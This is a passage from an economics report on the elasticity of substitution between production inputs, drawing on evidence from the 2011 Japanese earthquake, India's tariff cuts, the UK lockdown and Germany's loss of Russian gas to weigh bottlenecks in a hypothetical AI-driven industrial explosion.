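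Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which produces most of the world's advanced chips, would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world GDP. Under Hulten's theorem, chips alone could account for a loss that large only if chip sales were about a tenth of world GDP, and they are far smaller. Chips account for only part of the estimate, since a war would do much other damage. Still, Bloomberg Economics describes logic chips, which do the computing, as an essential input and expects a war to cut off much of the world's supply.

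## Evidence on how easily firms replace a missing input

The models make different assumptions about how easily firms can replace a missing input. If one supplier in twenty could not expand and capital could not move, total output could still rise 100-fold under GATE's default elasticity of substitution of 0.61, but could only slightly more than double under an elasticity of 0.2. Economists have measured this elasticity by studying firms that lost an input or faced a change in its price. Their estimates range from almost 0 to above 3, largely because some studies cover a few months and others several years.

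### The months after an earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 cut Japanese manufacturing output by about 15 percentage points within a month, and output did not return to trend until July. American factories that used Japanese parts had no warning, so their response shows how well they could manage without them. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) uses US customs and census records to follow these factories month by month. It focuses on the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, where parts from Japan made up about 22% of costs, compared with 1% at other firms.

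Nobody collects monthly output figures for each firm, so Boehm and colleagues used exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in. By this measure, the subsidiaries' output was 53% below trend by May, and it had fallen roughly in line with their imports of parts. Separate records show a similar pattern at Japanese-owned car plants in North America, where production was almost 60% below trend in May and back to normal by September.

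If inputs must be used in fixed proportions, output falls one-for-one with the supply of the missing input. Suppose imported parts make up 35% of a factory's costs, as they did at these subsidiaries, and half of them stop arriving while everything else stays the same. Output falls by 22% if the elasticity of substitution is 1, by 37% if it is 0.2, and by 50% with fixed proportions.

Boehm and colleagues then estimated the elasticities directly, by comparing each firm's inputs and output in the six months before the earthquake with those in the six months after. For the subsidiaries, they estimated an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and 0.03 between all materials and the firm's own capital and labour. The subsidiaries even bought less from other countries, presumably because parts from those countries were of little use without the Japanese ones.

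These firms may be an extreme case, since most of their imports came from within their corporate group and were probably specialised. But firms without a Japanese parent also had low elasticities between materials, at 0.4 to 0.6. Boehm and colleagues caution that the elasticity depends on how long the disruption lasts. Japanese supplies recovered within months, so factories had little reason to redesign their products to do without them.

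### Small suppliers and specialised parts

The Japanese parts were a large cost for the subsidiaries, but the worry about an industrial explosion is that a very cheap input could hold up production. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) provides better evidence on this. Listed American companies must name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales. Barrot and Sauvagnat used these reports to link suppliers with customers from 1978 to 2013, then looked at how the customers fared after a natural disaster struck the county where a supplier had its headquarters.

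The customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points after their suppliers' sales growth fell by 3.3 to 4.5 points, even though the average supplier accounted for only about 2.5% of a customer's costs. If a supplier mattered only in proportion to its share of costs, as Hulten's theorem implies for small changes, the customers would have lost about 0.1 points. If firms had to use inputs in fixed proportions, the customers would have lost as much as the suppliers did. The measured loss is much closer to the fixed-proportions prediction.

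A disaster at a supplier reduced customers' growth by 4 to 5 points if the supplier's industry sold mostly specialised goods, but by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, if it sold mostly standard goods. Barrot and Sauvagnat also classified suppliers by research spending and by patents, and found smaller gaps in the same direction. Yet specialised and standard suppliers accounted for similar shares of their customers' costs, so a model that weights inputs by cost would give both types similar weight. A robot maker's supplier of strain-wave reducers would presumably count as specialised, and its supplier of steel bar as standard.

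Customers did not make up the lost sales later. Across the whole sample, customers lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales their suppliers lost.

Atalay (2017), in *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, measured the elasticity for entire industries, using ordinary price changes instead of disasters. The method relies on a property of the CES function:

percentage change in an input's share of spending ≈ (1 − σ) × percentage change in its relative price.

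An input's share of spending rises with its price only if the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1. Shares did rise with prices in US input-output tables for 1997 to 2013, and Atalay's estimates of the elasticity between inputs from different industries are consistently below 0.2. In Atalay's model, shocks to individual industries cause 83% of the variation in US output growth when the elasticity is this low, but only 21% when it is 1.

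All three studies suggest that fixed proportions are a fair approximation for periods of up to about a year, at least for specialised parts.

### What changes after seven years

In 1991, India began to cut its import tariffs, which had varied widely by product, to a roughly uniform level of about 30%. Some materials became much cheaper relative to others, and stayed cheaper. In *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, Peter and Ruane (2022) compared what 5,150 Indian factories bought in 1989 and in 1996. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used only the part of each price change that the tariff cuts could explain.

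They sorted materials into eight broad groups, such as metals, rubber and plastics, and wood and paper, and estimated an elasticity of 3.1 between them, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.4. If a material accounts for 10% of a factory's spending on materials and becomes 10% more expensive relative to the rest, an elasticity of 3.1 means its share eventually falls to 8.3%. With an elasticity of 0.2, Atalay's upper limit, its share rises to 10.7%.

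An elasticity above 1 would remove the ceiling that a scarce input puts on output, but this estimate applies to fairly easy substitutions. Packing goods in plastic instead of cardboard, for example, counts as a switch between two of the eight groups. The study has much less bearing on whether a gearbox maker could do without precision grinders. All the materials remained on sale throughout, at moderately different prices. Some of the measured flexibility may come from factories that changed what they made, such as from plain to coloured carpets.

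Other inputs remained hard to replace after seven years. Peter and Ruane found an elasticity of 0.4 between energy, materials and services, and 0.6 between all purchased inputs and the factory's own capital and labour. The energy figure matters most because electricity is one of the slowest sectors to expand in Binder's transition model. If electricity supply falls behind, industry may still be unable to replace it with other inputs after seven years.

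The gap between 0.2 and 3.1 could have causes other than the length of the studies, because India and the United States differ in many ways. But Peter and Ruane (2026), in *Intermediate Input Substitutability*, also found much lower elasticities within India over shorter periods and for more temporary price changes. This is good evidence that the length of the period and the permanence of the price change explain a large part of the gap.

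Firms gain flexibility in stages. In the first days or weeks, a factory can draw on its stocks, so a shortage may do no harm. Once the stocks run out, it has only its existing machines and designs, and the elasticity is lowest. Over the following months, it can look for other suppliers, though long-term contracts may tie it to the old ones and it may have to test the new parts. Redesigning a product or reorganising a plant takes longer and costs money, so a firm will do it only if it expects the shortage to last. In one version of this idea, which economists call "putty-clay", a firm can choose almost any mix of inputs before it builds a plant, but very few afterwards.

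### How Britain came to need less land

Over still longer periods, people invent techniques that do not need the scarce input. Land was the main fixed input of the pre-industrial economy, since it supplied food, fuel and fodder for working animals. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson use wage and population records going back to 1250 to trace England's dependence on land.

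Until 1600, wages rose when plague reduced the population and fell when it recovered, as one would expect if more people had to share the same land. After 1760, the population and the capital stock grew very quickly, but rents rose only modestly. If land had remained as important as before, landowners would have kept the same share of output, and rents would have risen as fast as the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore infer that land was rapidly becoming less important. They attribute this to steam power, which ran on coal and so needed very little land. They estimate that this change accounts for much of the faster growth during the Industrial Revolution, and that rising productivity contributed less.

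Land, the most important input of the old economy, stopped limiting growth, which is encouraging for anyone who expects an AI-run economy to get around its bottlenecks. But Bouscasse and colleagues allow the weight of land in the production formula to change over time, rather than estimating an elasticity. That change amounts to a new recipe, and it took about a century. Binder's model allows a choice among recipes from different decades, but only ones that industry has already used. Steam power was new, and Britain had to build mines, engines and canals before it could benefit.

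### Two forecasts and what happened

Forecasts can also test a model's assumptions about substitution. When the United Kingdom went into lockdown in March 2020, some industries closed and others lost workers or customers. That May, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues forecast the damage using a model based on an input-output table with 55 industries, which they describe in *In and out of lockdown* (2021).

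The usual production functions gave absurd results. A function that requires every input in fixed proportions implies that closing restaurants would stop steel mills, because steel companies buy restaurant meals for staff and clients. A CES function with a single elasticity errs in the opposite direction, implying that a mill could replace iron with restaurant meals.

Pichler and colleagues asked industry analysts whether each industry could continue production for two months without the input it buys from each other industry. The analysts rated each input as critical, not critical or in between. For example, a steel mill cannot run without iron and energy, but it can run for quite a while without management consultants. The model required critical inputs in fixed proportions and ignored the non-critical ones.

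It predicted that British GDP in the second quarter of 2020 would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate was 22.1%. The median forecast by other institutions was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England expected a fall of 30%.

The match is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about substitution than it seems, because several combinations of assumptions fitted well. Pichler and colleagues found that assuming more flexible production could offset assuming a more severe lockdown. The simulated economy almost collapsed when they combined severe shocks with fixed proportions for every input, and the recession was far too small when they combined mild shocks with easy substitution, but several combinations in between worked. The results also improved with better data on inventories. For single industries, the revised model was off by 12 percentage points on average, and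 it did badly for vehicle manufacturing, probably the industry in the table most like robot production.

The survey approach is still the most useful one here for models of an industrial explosion. Asking engineers the same question about thousands of narrow inputs would show where fixed proportions are realistic and where they are only a product of the accounts.

Germany provides a second test. On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) forecast in *What if?* that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would leave German GDP 0.5% to 3% lower than it would otherwise have been, at a time when many people in Germany feared an industrial collapse. They compared this loss with the 4.5% fall in GDP in the pandemic year of 2020. They reasoned that firms and households would find other fuels or use less, and that customers could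 import some energy-intensive products.

A small amount of flexibility makes a very large difference in such a case. If gas accounts for 1% of an economy's spending and the supply falls by 30%, the CES function gives these losses:

| Elasticity (σ) | Fall in total output |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 30% |
| 0.04 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% |

Russia reduced gas deliveries over the summer of 2022 and stopped sending any through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. German GDP still grew in 2022 and fell by less than 1% in 2023. These figures are consistent with the forecast, which was for a loss relative to normal growth, though high interest rates and weak exports also affected them. The outcome rules out anything like fixed proportions for the whole economy.

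Germany's loss of Russian gas was a less severe test than the one Bachmann and colleagues considered. Germany had several months to fill its gas stores and find other suppliers, and the following winter was mild. Much of the adjustment consisted of buying gas from those other suppliers, which would not be possible for the world as a whole in a global gas shortage.

### Less time to adjust

If an economy doubles every year, its firms have to adapt much faster than the firms in any of these studies. The last column shows how much such an economy would grow in the time each study covers.

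| Study | Time to adjust | Measured elasticity | Growth at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues | 6 months | 0.2 to 0.6 between materials | 1.4-fold |
| Atalay | 1 year | Below 0.2 between industries' products | 2-fold |
| Peter and Ruane | 7 years | 3.1 between groups of materials; 0.4 between energy, materials and services | 128-fold |

The elasticities in the table are measurements, but applying them to an industrial explosion is conjecture. On a plain reading, the low values should apply to the first doubling or two, and firms would become as flexible as the Indian factories only after the economy had grown a hundredfold. Peter and Ruane also cite research on international trade in which full adjustment took seven to ten years.

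Fast growth might speed up adjustment, because firms are most flexible when they build new plants. If 6.5% of capital wears out each year, as GATE assumes, about 9% of capital is less than a year old in an economy growing at 3% a year, compared with more than half in an economy that doubles every year. A design that avoids a scarce part could therefore spread through industry within a year or two if it exists when firms order their new plants. None of these studies tests this, because they all cover economies where most plants were old.

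AI engineers might also shorten the redesign. They could search for alternatives to thousands of parts at once and test many of them in simulation. But a redesigned product may also need new tooling, new suppliers and months of trials. If half of a seven-year adjustment is design work and AI does that half ten times as fast, the adjustment still takes almost four years. An economy that doubled annually would grow about 14-fold in that time. The actual split between design and construction is unknown, so AI's effect could be much larger or smaller.

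All the evidence also comes from slow-growing economies where supply fell or prices changed, not from one where demand doubled every year. The wartime programmes described earlier did face a surge in demand, but those figures measure how fast output grew, not how easily firms replaced inputs. Replacing inputs would be easier in a boom in one respect, because firms would expect high demand to last and so would have more reason to redesign their products than a factory waiting for a Japanese port to reopen.

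In other respects, replacing an input would be harder in a boom. After a local disaster, a customer can often turn to a competing supplier with spare capacity, but in a boom all the suppliers would be busy and many inputs would run short together. The first version of the pandemic model, described in *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), shows how strong demand can make a shortage worse. In a simulation where factories lost workers but customers kept buying as usual, IT firms ran out of a critical manufactured input sooner than in one where demand also fell. As a result, they produced less early in the lockdown.

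Growth also requires far more substitution than coping with a cut. In the gas example, an elasticity of 0.1 limits the loss to 2.3%. But with the same elasticity, if every other input quadrupled while the gas supply stayed at its pre-cut level, output would rise to only 1.7 times its original level.
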